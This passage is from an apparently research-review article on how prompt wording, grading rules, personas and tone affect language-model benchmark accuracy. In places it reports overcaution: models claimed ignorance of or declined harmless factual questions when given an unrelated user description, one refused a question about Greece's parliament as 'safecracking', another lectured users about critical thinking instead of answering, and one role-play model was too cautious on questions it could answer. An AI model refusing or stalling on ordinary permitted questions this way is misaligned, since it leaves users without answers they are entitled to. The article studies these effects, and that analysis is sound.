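The first part is the variance of the questions' average marks, where each question's marks are averaged over all its versions. It is large when a model consistently gets some questions right and others wrong, so it is called item difficulty. The second part is the variance of the marks within each question, averaged over the questions. It is large when a model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others.

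Suppose a model answers three questions in four versions each. It gets one right every time, one wrong every time and one right in two versions out of four. The average marks are 1, 0 and 0.5, and their variance is 0.167. The variances within the questions are 0, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.083. The two parts add up to the total variance, 0.25. Brittleness is the second part divided by the total, so here it is one-third. For a model's overall score, the researchers add up each quantity over the benchmarks before dividing:

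brittleness = Σ prompt variance / Σ total variance

Brittleness is about one-half for most of the open models (those whose weights anyone can download) and more than one-quarter for the commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. On MMLU and GPQA, prompt variance makes up more than half of the total variance.

These scores do not measure lost accuracy. A question adds to brittleness whether the altered wording turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. The score is also a share of the total variation in correctness, so it can be high for a model that rarely makes mistakes. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right in every version and the other five right half the time, its accuracy is 97.5% and its brittleness is 51%. A model that always gets 50 right, always gets 40 wrong and gets ten right half the time has an accuracy of 55% and a brittleness of only 10%, although twice as many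 of its answers depend on the version. Romanou and colleagues attribute the high brittleness of MMLU and GPQA to a related effect, in which many models now know the material about equally well, so wording accounts for more of the variation.

Run-to-run noise also inflates brittleness. The full equation has a third term for how much the marks vary when the same model receives the identical prompt again. Estimating it requires repeated runs, but Brittlebench has only one run per version, so any noise counts as sensitivity to wording. If a model has an even chance of getting a question right whatever the wording, its marks will vary across versions by chance, and the question will look highly sensitive to wording. Romanou and colleagues therefore describe the prompt share as an upper bound.

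#### How far accuracy fell

The table gives Brittlebench's absolute drops in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks. "Padding" means five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. "Added context" includes personas, emotional phrases and explanatory rewording.

| Model | Baseline (%) | Letters and words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
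| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each entry in the table is the worst result in its group. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points with extra spaces, 4.6 with small words deleted, 4.3 with typos, and 1.9 or less with each of the other three changes to letters and words. The mean of the six is 3.2 points, about half the 6.5 shown in the table. Choosing the worst of several noisy results also tends to exaggerate the loss. The table shows zero when every change in a group raised accuracy, as with Llama 3.1 8B, which gained between 1.8 and 3.2 points from the three kinds of paraphrase.

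The performance drop of "as much as ∼21%" in the study's summary corresponds to the 21.6 percentage points that Llama 3.1 8B lost when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. Its accuracy fell by half in relative terms, from 43.5% to 21.9%, which is about the level of random guessing.

The averages also depend on which six benchmarks the researchers chose. When they resampled the benchmarks, the 95% interval for the loss of accuracy from the worst change to letters and words was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. This is good evidence that heavy damage to the text lowers both models' accuracy, but the size of the loss is uncertain. For most models, plain paraphrases lowered accuracy by about a point or less.

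GPT-5 is an exception. It lost 4.6 to 5.7 points with the three kinds of paraphrase and about 4 points with a persona, an emotional phrase or spaces around punctuation, but almost nothing with padding. That such different changes led to similar losses suggests a shared cause other than the wording, perhaps a difference in how GPT-5 formatted its answers, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

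### Whether rigid grading explains the losses

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are graded. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed in the wording of the instructions, the labels on the options and the way they requested an answer. They graded the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities that a model gave to the options, without having it write a response. In the alternative method, another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the written response and judged whether it matched the correct answer.

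On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% over the 12 templates under the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When Gemini judged written answers, the standard deviation was 0.005. The paper gives the range under the judge as 0.17, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, so 0.17 is probably a misprint for 0.017. With Gemini as the judge, the average correlation between two templates' rankings of the four open models also rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

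The problem is rigid marking, not automatic marking in general. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, Hua and colleagues used software that recognizes equivalent expressions, and accuracy was about as stable as with the judge. Janeiro and colleagues found another distortion in scoring by probability. They trained one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so both had the same information to learn from. On one science benchmark, the smallest English model scored 5.3 points higher than its Spanish counterpart when scored by the probabilities of the options, but the two scored the same when they wrote their own answers. Part of the probability-based score reflected how familiar a model was with the benchmark's phrasing.

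A model used as a judge is also sensitive to wording. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave grading models five equivalent versions of their instructions. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.89 when the instructions stayed the same, but averaged 0.47 across the rewordings when the models rated answers against a known correct one. Those models used a five-point scale, which leaves more room for disagreement than the right-or-wrong verdicts used by Hua and colleagues. Hua and colleagues found that their judge's verdicts closely matched those of human annotators, and that a second judge gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge.

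The averages are stable, but their human check found questions that the model answered correctly in some templates and incorrectly in others. Annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark, each in all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions received the same mark in every template, but on GPQA Diamond only 52% did. Some of this variation may be noise, and 12 templates give more opportunities for a change than a single pair does. But grading error cannot explain it, since people read the answers.

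The objection applies to only some of Brittlebench's results. Romanou and colleagues scored the multiple-choice questions with software that read the model's chosen letter, not by probability. The models could reason in writing but then had to put the letter in a marked field. A model that chose correctly but left out the field would presumably be marked wrong. This explanation is most plausible for smaller models' losses from padding. When the prompt also contained solved examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.1% on the direct questions and 10.7% with quotation marks around the prompt. Random guessing should score at least about 20%, so many of the responses probably contained no readable letter.

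Grading problems could also affect the brittleness scores and the rankings. If an answer is readable in one version and unreadable in another, the difference counts as sensitivity to wording. Romanou and colleagues found that a single alteration changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, and that padding with quotation marks and line breaks disrupted it most.

The losses on programming tasks have a different explanation. Qwen3 32B's success rate fell from 37.2% to 0.9% when words in the prompt were split or misspelled, largely because the model copied these errors into its programs. A program that contains "numbe r" will not run. This is a failure for anyone who wants working code, but it does not show that the model misunderstood the task.

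Unreadable answers do not explain the whole loss from damaged text in Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate analysis of typos, deleted small words and extra spaces, Romanou and colleagues excluded questions whose answers the software could not read. Accuracy without step-by-step reasoning still fell from 92.0% to 89.2%. The same three changes lowered accuracy by an average of 5.1 points in the main results. Unreadable answers may explain some of that larger loss, although the two analyses may also weight the benchmarks differently.

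Hua and colleagues also did not test damage to the wording of the questions, since their templates left the questions unchanged. Where the studies overlap, they largely agree. Hua and colleagues found that rewording the instructions hardly changes average accuracy, and Brittlebench shows small losses for most models when a clean paraphrase replaces the original wording. A judge model or a person would need to regrade Brittlebench's responses, particularly those from the small models, to determine how much of the remaining difference between the studies' results is due to grading.

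### Refusals, cut-off answers and unreadable answers

A response may lack a usable answer because the model declined, the response reached the length limit, or the software could not find the answer in it. The table shows how much the rule for counting these responses affects the measured loss of accuracy, using the earlier example of a model that answers 80 of 100 direct questions correctly and refuses ten of the framed versions.

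| Treatment of the ten refusals | Eight of the ten were right when asked directly | All ten were wrong when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 80.0% to 72.0% | 80.0% to 80.0% |
| Remove from the framed version only | 80.0% to 80.0% | 80.0% to 88.9% |
| Remove those questions from both versions | 80.0% to 80.0% | 88.9% to 88.9% |

*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts every refusal and unreadable or missing response as wrong. This keeps the number of questions the same for every model and stops a model from raising its score by declining the hard ones. It also matches a user's experience, because a refusal leaves the question unanswered. But a zero given for this reason may not measure ability. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, content filters had blocked some of the answers that scored zero,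 according to the logs. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in several languages, reports refusal rates separately. GPT-4o refused 0.4% of the questions overall but 2% of those in Zulu, which may reflect OpenAI's policies as well as the model's ability.

Removing refusals from each version separately is the riskiest rule, since the versions can end up being scored on different questions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) mostly uses this rule to compare ordinary models with copies trained to sound warmer. On 14,000 medical responses, one ordinary model refused 633 times and its warm copy 50 times. If the ordinary model tended to refuse the questions it found hardest, removing its refusals made it look more accurate than it was. The study also identifies refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so a medical answer containing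 "I cannot rule out" could be wrongly counted as a refusal.

*Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, a 2026 study comparing English and Norwegian prompts, removes a question from every version if a model refused it in any. Content filters stopped 26 of the 1,400 planned responses, all to Norwegian prompts, and removing the affected questions left 337 responses in each version. This method compares the remaining questions fairly but leaves out the effect of refusals. The omission matters most for scrambled and encoded questions, which models may decline because they cannot decipher them.

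Cut-off answers need a different remedy because the tester sets the output limit. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports that its limits cut off 65% of responses on MMLU, and recommends limits that keep that share below 5%. The same limit can cut off more answers to one version of a prompt than to the other. In the Norwegian study, 58 responses ended without closing punctuation when the prompts and requested answers were in Norwegian, compared with 13 when they were in English, probably because Norwegian text takes more tokens.

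A response cut off by the token limit might have been correct if it had finished. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) recorded cut-off responses separately from wrong answers for models from two families, Qwen and DeepSeek. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of 450 Qwen responses to mathematics problems ended before giving an answer, compared with 5 of 300 from DeepSeek. When they reran the DeepSeek problems with a limit of 8,192, all five reached an answer, and the software marked three right and two wrong. Rerunning both versions with a higher limit is therefore better than guessing how the answers would have ended.

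Answers that the grading software cannot read need regrading by a method that can. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* found that software could not read 12.4% of the smallest model's MMLU responses but only 5.4% of the largest model's, so format errors exaggerated the difference in ability. Yang and Hou show how regrading more of one model's answers than another's can distort a comparison. DeepSeek scored 7.9 points below Qwen in mathematics under their original software, but 6.9 points above it after three language models reviewed suspected grading errors. The models reviewed 70 of DeepSeek's responses and only 24 of Qwen's, so DeepSeek had more chances to gain marks.

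Once the tester has rerun cut-off responses and regraded unreadable ones, two methods of calculating accuracy are useful. The first counts every remaining non-answer as wrong and shows how often a user gets a correct answer. The second includes only questions that have a readable answer with both wordings and shows whether the answers themselves became less accurate. Jiang and Zhai use the first method for accuracy and the second for their paired comparisons. If accuracy falls under the first method but not the second, the change in wording has made the model answer less often, with no sign that its answers are less accurate.

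## Role-play and personas

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, users began opening their prompts with lines such as "Act as a mathematician." They expected a model to reason better in a fitting role, and some early research supported this. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong et al., 2024) reported gains on reasoning problems using roles that included a coin, for a task about coin flips.

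Much of the early evidence was weak. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, often without giving the version, and some never ran the same task without a persona. Averages could also mislead. Most of the gain Kim, Yang and Jung found for GPT-4 came from a single letter-joining task.

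### 162 roles and no reliable gain

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, ran a much larger test with a proper baseline, a prompt containing only the question. They asked open models from the FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects. Their 162 roles consisted of 112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as "mother" and "friend". They assigned each role both to the model ("You are a lawyer") and to its listener ("You are talking to a lawyer").

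No role gave significantly higher accuracy than the question alone. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy, as "ecologist" did for Mistral. More roles lowered accuracy for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 than for the smaller Llama 3 model, while none of the 162 roles affected Qwen2.5 at either 7 or 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was slightly higher when the role matched the question's subject, and when the prompt named the listener's role rather than the model's.

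Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy would rise considerably if each question were paired with its best role, but their methods for predicting that role often did no better than choosing one at random. The potential gain is also less impressive than it sounds, because 162 random guesses at a four-option question would almost certainly include the right answer.

### Short and long expert personas

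*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* tested whether the effect depends on the task and on the persona's length. The minimal personas, such as "You are a mathematician", had about five tokens. The long ones had about 150, and one described a mathematician who "double-check[s] every arithmetic operation". The minimal personas caused the drop on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0% described earlier, and the long ones lowered accuracy further, to 66.3%.

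Results on open-ended tasks were mixed. The researchers used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn tasks in eight categories, and had another model grade the responses from 1 to 10. Long personas raised scores for writing, role-play, reasoning, information extraction (by 0.65) and science (by 0.60). They lowered scores for coding (by 0.65), the humanities (by 0.20) and mathematics (by 0.10). Each category has only ten tasks, and the reported margins of error are often around half a point, so the smaller changes mean little. The researchers attribute the gain in science to a more structured format that suited the grading model, since the persona added no facts.

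The losses on MMLU varied widely between models. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Average persona" is the mean over all 12 personas, most of them unrelated to the question, and "matched expert" is the persona closest to the subject.

| Model | Default prompt | Empty system prompt | Average persona | Matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7 | 71.3 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | – | 58.4 | 58.4 |
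| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 53.1 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 52.6 | 51.5 | 35.1 | 34.4 |

The matched expert persona gave higher accuracy than the average persona on two of the five models, lower on two and the same on one. R1-Distill-Qwen, for example, scored 35.1% with the average persona and 34.4% with the matched expert. Most of the loss therefore came from adding any persona, whatever its expertise. For Llama, part of the loss came from removing the built-in system prompt, which the baseline kept and the personas replaced. Emptying that prompt by itself lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

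Llama's remaining loss of accuracy looks more like a scoring problem than missing knowledge. The researchers used the same "helpful assistant" persona as the stand-in expert for two groups of subjects. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.0% in one group, but from 77.3% to 21.8% in the other, which is worse than random guessing. The researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D instead of having the model write an answer. Hua and colleagues found that this method exaggerates the effects of wording. A persona may make a model more likely to begin with a full sentence, which would make the letter probabilities a poor guide to its choice. The method also prevented the two R1 models from writing out their reasoning, which their developers had trained them to do.

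### A physician sitting an exam

The size of the largest drop from an expert role on a medical test also depends on which prompt is used for comparison. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) tested five small models on 200 questions from each of three medical benchmarks, using five prompt styles. The role-play style for MedQA, which uses questions from US licensing exams, began "You are a physician taking a medical licensing exam." Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 26.5% in that style and 48.0% with a bare prompt, a drop of 21.5 points. It scored 44.5% with the original form of the question, so the drop from that baseline is 18 points.

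Phi-3 Mini scored 44.5% both with the original form and with another style that began "You are a medical expert", so telling the model it was an expert did not by itself lower its accuracy. Hariprasad's ten-token limit on every response may have mattered more. One role-play response was cut off at "The correct answer is A: Inferior v", and a slightly longer preamble would have pushed the letter past the limit. Across all five styles, 105 of Phi-3 Mini's 1,000 MedQA responses contained no readable answer. The role-play style had 36 fewer correct answers than the original, and unreadable responses could account for the whole drop if enough of them came from role-play, but the published figures do not break them down by style.

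In Hariprasad's results, role-play lowered accuracy in ten of twelve comparisons with the original wording among the four models trained to follow instructions. The two exceptions were on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, where accuracy rose from 59.5% to 65.0% for Llama 3.2 and from 42.5% to 47.5% for Phi-3 Mini. These increases contradict Hariprasad's conclusion that role-play lowered accuracy for every model and dataset.

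### Expertise, names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo and colleagues reasoned that an expert persona should at least not make a model's answers worse, while a persona's name or favourite colour should make no difference. They had nine open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, write out answers to 21,575 questions about facts, logic and mathematics across 27 tasks.

Expert personas raised accuracy or did not change it significantly in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. The best result came from Llama 3.1 70B, whose accuracy rose in 37% of tasks and fell in none when its persona specialized in the topic of the question. Gemma 2 27B did worse with very narrow specialists, losing accuracy in 22% of tasks and gaining in 11%.

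On average, only the specialized experts produced a significant gain. Another model wrote each of these personas after reading the question, so part of the gain may come from hints in the personas. For example, "expert in properties of the ceiling function", unlike "expert in math", indicates which concept the problem needs.

Irrelevant attributes did more harm. Adding a line such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green" changed accuracy significantly in 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drop was almost 30 points. These figures come from the worst of twelve names or six colours, so they exaggerate the harm from a typical one. Even if names had no effect, twelve independent comparisons, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a significant loss, would produce at least one such loss 26% of the time. But a regression that included all the names and colours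 still showed a significant average loss.

The researchers tried to prevent this by telling the models that irrelevant attributes should not affect their answers, or by having them answer without the persona and then revise the answer in character. Both methods made the models with at least 70 billion parameters less sensitive to names and colours, but tended to make matters worse for smaller models.

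### Advice and explanation

Many people use expert roles when asking for advice, where there is no answer key. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions in six fields. The prompts gave it no role, a general expert role, or one of 38 specialist roles that software selected for the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on each of six qualities, without being told which prompt had produced them.

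Giving the model a specialist role, chosen by the better of two methods, raised the grade for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered the grade for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy barely changed, from 4.05 without a role to 4.01 with one. The role slightly raised the overall grade on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain (from 4.38 to 4.40), but lowered it on requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation (from 4.44 to 4.32).

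Specialist answers were also longer, with more caveats and technical terms, and a grading model may mistake these for expertise. Another model graded accuracy without verified answers to check against, so the grades are weaker evidence than benchmark scores. But they agree with *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, which describes the effects of personas on accuracy in earlier research as small, uneven and hard to predict.

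### Descriptions of the person asking

*Who's Asking?* tested user personas, which describe the person asking and give the model no role, on six models and five sets of factual questions. Two classifiers first removed questions that might be subjective. Each question appeared alone, with a description of someone likely to ask it, and with a description of a randomly chosen person, such as an aspiring shipbroker.

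The researchers compared the paired answers with McNemar's test. Unrelated descriptions significantly lowered accuracy in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset and significantly raised it in none. PubMedQA was the only dataset on which accuracy fell significantly for all six models. The table gives the percentages of correct answers to PubMedQA's 809 remaining questions.

| Model | No description | Related description | Unrelated description |
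|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.0 | 48.2 | 36.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 39.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4 | 50.8 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 41.8 |

Claude Sonnet 3 lost 22 points, or 55% of its correct answers. In counts, it went from 325 right to 146. Even if none of the 146 had been among the original 325, which would give the largest possible number of discordant pairs, McNemar's statistic would be

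χ² = (|325 − 146| − 1)² / (325 + 146) = 67.3

against the 3.84 needed for significance. The same model had an even larger absolute drop on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 87.6% to 60.0%. The other five models lost at most 1.2 points there. On GPQA, no model's loss was significant.

Much of the loss came from responses that did not attempt an answer. PubMedQA's answers are "yes", "no" or "maybe", so random guessing would score about 33%, well above Claude Sonnet 3's 18%. The researchers examined 2,000 discordant pairs from all the models and datasets, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 helping to classify the responses. In 868, a model claimed not to know something, often though it answered the same question correctly without the description. In 206, the model declined because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. One model refused to help with safecracking when a user described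 as a skilled safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli. The categories overlap, and the sample includes answers that became correct as well as answers that became wrong, so these counts do not give exact shares of the lost accuracy.

A short instruction recovered some of the losses, which also suggests that the models still had the knowledge. All the results above were obtained with a system prompt telling the model to be an objective question-answering assistant. An unrelated description changed Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, by 22% in relative terms without this instruction and by 0.3% with it. The instruction contained no facts about the questions, so it can only have changed how the model used what it knew.

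Some descriptions of the user still caused large losses in accuracy. Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 31.5% to 14.5% when the user was described as someone who accepts information without checking it, and to 16.0% when the user was described as a sceptic who demands sources. On TriviaQA, the same model stayed above 91% with both descriptions. Claude Sonnet 3 sometimes lectured credulous users about critical thinking instead of answering the question.

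The gains from related descriptions are harder to interpret, because the models under test wrote those descriptions to fit the questions. One description, written for a question about where the biologist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, mentioned research "in German universities", which narrows down the answer. A fair test would need descriptions that fit the topic without adding information about the answer.

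### Explanations for the losses

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* suggests that a persona makes a model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. This would explain why accuracy fell more with longer personas and in models with more training in obeying system prompts. This is a conjecture, since the researchers did not measure recall separately, and scoring by letter probabilities could produce the same pattern.

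Length is another possible cause, but the long personas also had different content from the short ones, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of length. On MT-Bench, the two R1 models did better on reasoning, coding and science with any persona, including unrelated ones. The researchers attribute this to the longer prompt, but they did not test neutral text of the same length. Other results are evidence against length as a general cause of accuracy losses. Kassis gave Gemini 3.8 Flash thousands of words of professional instructions with almost no effect on accuracy, and related user descriptions did not cause the losses that unrelated ones did.

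Several studies have tested whether a mismatch between the role and the question lowers accuracy. The effect is small for the model's own role. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared experts in the right field, a related field and an unrelated field, and each step closer to the question added only 0.2 points on average. Zheng and colleagues found that similarity between the role and the question predicted accuracy only weakly, though better than how common the role's words were or how predictable the prompt was to the model. The mismatch matters much more for user personas, at least on PubMedQA and for older models.

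*Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) proposes that a role helps only if the model correctly understands the persona and its field. To test this, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B increasingly detailed personas in subjects where role-play had helped little, and the extra detail sometimes lowered accuracy. More detail also makes the prompt longer, so the experiment does not separate the effect of understanding from the effect of length. Hariprasad suggests that small models struggle to play a doctor and solve a problem at once, or that a role disrupts the prompt format they learned in training, but the study tests neither explanation.

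### A model told to be a toddler

Suppose a prompt tells a model to be a toddler and then asks for the capital of Australia. The reply "Kangaroo!" is wrong according to the answer key, but a toddler might well say it. Whether the model lost accuracy or followed an instruction depends on what the prompt asked for. The model failed if the user wanted the capital in a toddler's voice, but if the user wanted to know what a toddler would say, "Canberra" would be the worse answer. In that second case, the role changes the correct response, so the prompts with and without the role are no longer a matched pair.

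The reply can do harm under either reading. If a company puts the role in a system prompt that its customers never see, a customer who wants to know the capital would get a wrong answer from a model that is following the company's instructions. This risk is a good reason to measure how often such replies occur, but it does not show that the model has become unable to name the capital.

*When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues, 2026) tested three small reasoning models in six roles, from kindergarten student to university teacher. The models answered 1,568 four-option exam questions at four levels, from elementary school to A-level, the British exams for school leavers. When the prompt assigned a role only with a line such as "You are a kindergarten student", the models often sounded like the character but kept nearly all their accuracy. Qwen3.5-4B scored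 91.6% without a role and an average of 91.5% with one.

Giving these models only a role therefore did not make them answer wrongly, but explicitly stating the role's limits did. In one version, the prompt told the model to return "idk" for questions beyond the role's ability. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over the roles, with questions divided by whether someone in the role should be able to answer them.

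| Model | Within the role: role only | Within the role: told to use "idk" | Beyond the role: role only | Beyond the role: told to use "idk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.1 | 92.0 | 89.8 | 43.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 91.2 | 78.8 | 84.4 | 37.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 88.1 | 87.8 | 81.1 | 80.2 |

Qwen's accuracy fell 46 points on questions beyond the role and only one point on the rest, as expected of a model following the instruction. Its accuracy on the full set of questions varied greatly with the role, so the pattern cannot be fully explained by the possibility that any disturbance might reduce accuracy more on harder questions. Gemma also followed the instruction but was too cautious, losing 12 points on questions it should still have answered. OLMo largely failed to apply the role's limits.

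An "idk" counted as incorrect, so these drops do not show how many wrong answers the models gave. Another prompt told the models to guess at random when a question was beyond the role, which should give about 25% accuracy on four-option questions. Qwen still got 73% of those questions right.

Sarapat and colleagues treat correct answers beyond the role's knowledge as failures because they want models that can simulate real pupils. A researcher testing whether a role reduces accuracy would count the same answers as successes. Both interpretations are valid, so a report of "lower performance" under an ignorant role means little unless the reader knows which one the researchers used.

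To tell whether a model is acting or unable to answer, a tester can ask for two answers, one in character and one that is actually correct, or drop the role and repeat the question. If the model then answers correctly, it was able to answer while in the role. A tester can also include questions the character should be able to answer. When Sarapat and colleagues began OLMo's response with a reminder of its role, its accuracy fell from 81.1% to 24.9% on questions beyond the role, but also from 88.1% to 51.1% on questions within it. Following the role explains the first drop but not the second, which is a real loss of accuracy under that prompt.

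Faithful role-play cannot explain a wrong answer from a model in an expert role, because an expert, such as a physician asked a medical question, should answer correctly. If accuracy falls under an expert role, and grading and chance do not explain the fall, the role made the answers worse. If accuracy rises without any hint in the prompt, the model was not using all of its ability on the direct question, since a job title contains no medical facts.

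When a user asks a model to play an ignorant role, lower accuracy may be what the user wanted, and unchanged accuracy may mean that the model ignored the role. Averaging results for expert and ignorant roles would therefore combine unwanted errors with requested ones. The role of an expert in an unrelated field falls between the two. Luz de Araujo and colleagues expect a history expert to do worse at mathematics than a mathematics expert, but the prompt does not describe the historian as bad at mathematics. A fall in accuracy is easier to interpret with user personas, because a customer who mentions being an orthodontist has not asked for less accurate answers about geography.

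## Tone, urgency and leading premises

Politeness, flattery, insults, threats and urgency are neutral framing in the sense that, however emotional, they don't favour any answer. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, adding "Hurry, my job depends on this!" gives the model no reason to choose Sydney over Canberra, but adding "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney" does. Neutral framing can affect accuracy only by changing how the model works on the question or presents its answer, and there is no obvious reason to expect this to raise accuracy rather than lower it.

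A leading prompt suggests an answer, so accuracy should rise when the suggestion is right and fall when it is wrong. A fair test therefore includes both right and wrong suggestions, and measures how often the model gives the suggested answer as well as how often it answers correctly.

### Rudeness and two questions out of 50

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported that GPT-4o answered more accurately when they insulted it. They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, then asked GPT-4o each one in five tones. Very polite prompts began with a line such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", very rude ones began with a line such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", and neutral ones had no prefix. They ran the 50 questions again in a follow-up with the same main title (Dobariya and Kumar,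 2026). The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs in each study.

| Experiment | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published October 2025 | 80.8 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| Run February 2026 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the first experiment, the accuracy gap between very polite and very rude prompts was four percentage points, or two of the 50 questions. In the second, the gap was 0.4 points, and the neutral prompts, which had ranked in the middle in the first, had the lowest accuracy.

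The first experiment did report statistically significant differences, but its tests compared the ten runs with each other, so they show only that the difference recurs on the same 50 questions. If each of *N* questions gets *R* runs in each tone, the standard error of the average difference is roughly

√[(σ_Q² + σ_R²/*R*) / *N*]

σ_Q² is the variance of the true effect of tone across questions, and σ_R² is the run-to-run noise variance for a single question. Averaging ten runs cuts the noise term to a tenth but does not change σ_Q².

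If the question is the unit of analysis, the four-point gap is weak evidence. In the most favorable case, two of the 50 questions changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way. Statistical significance would require six changes in the same direction, a gap of 12 points.

The effect of tone can vary greatly between questions. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with one wording, and another question 63 points more often with the other. Run-to-run noise cannot produce gaps that large over 100 runs. Across all the questions, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. They also compared how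 many questions each model got right with each wording in all 100 runs, in at least 90 and in at least 51. Only one of these six comparisons was significant, in favour of "please" for GPT-4o mini. A set of 50 questions can therefore favour either tone, depending on which questions it contains.

### Larger tests of tone

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, used the same kinds of prefix on 1,446 questions from six MMLU subjects. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, ran every version ten times, and calculated margins of error over questions. Across 36 comparisons of very rude wording with neutral or very polite wording (two for each subject and model), accuracy was lower with the very rude wording in 27, higher in five and the same in four.

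That count is weak evidence because each very rude score appears in two comparisons, so a score that is low by chance counts against rudeness twice. Three of the 36 differences were significant, when about two would be by chance. Neutral wording scored higher in all three, which were in philosophy or law, and the largest difference was 3.2 points. When Cai and colleagues pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, three of 12 comparisons with very rude wording were significant, and the very rude wording scored 1.4 to 1.9 points lower in each. It is therefore plausible that insults slightly reduce accuracy for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no significant differences in any comparison.

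The 2026 follow-up by Dobariya and Kumar also used 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject, and added flattery and threats. One threat read, "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." Two months later, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) tested the same four models on 570 MMLU questions with new prefixes. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the seven tones.

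| Model | Experiment | Neutral | Flattering | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | May 2026 | 82.4 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| | July 2026 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | May 2026 | 70.9 | 60.5 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
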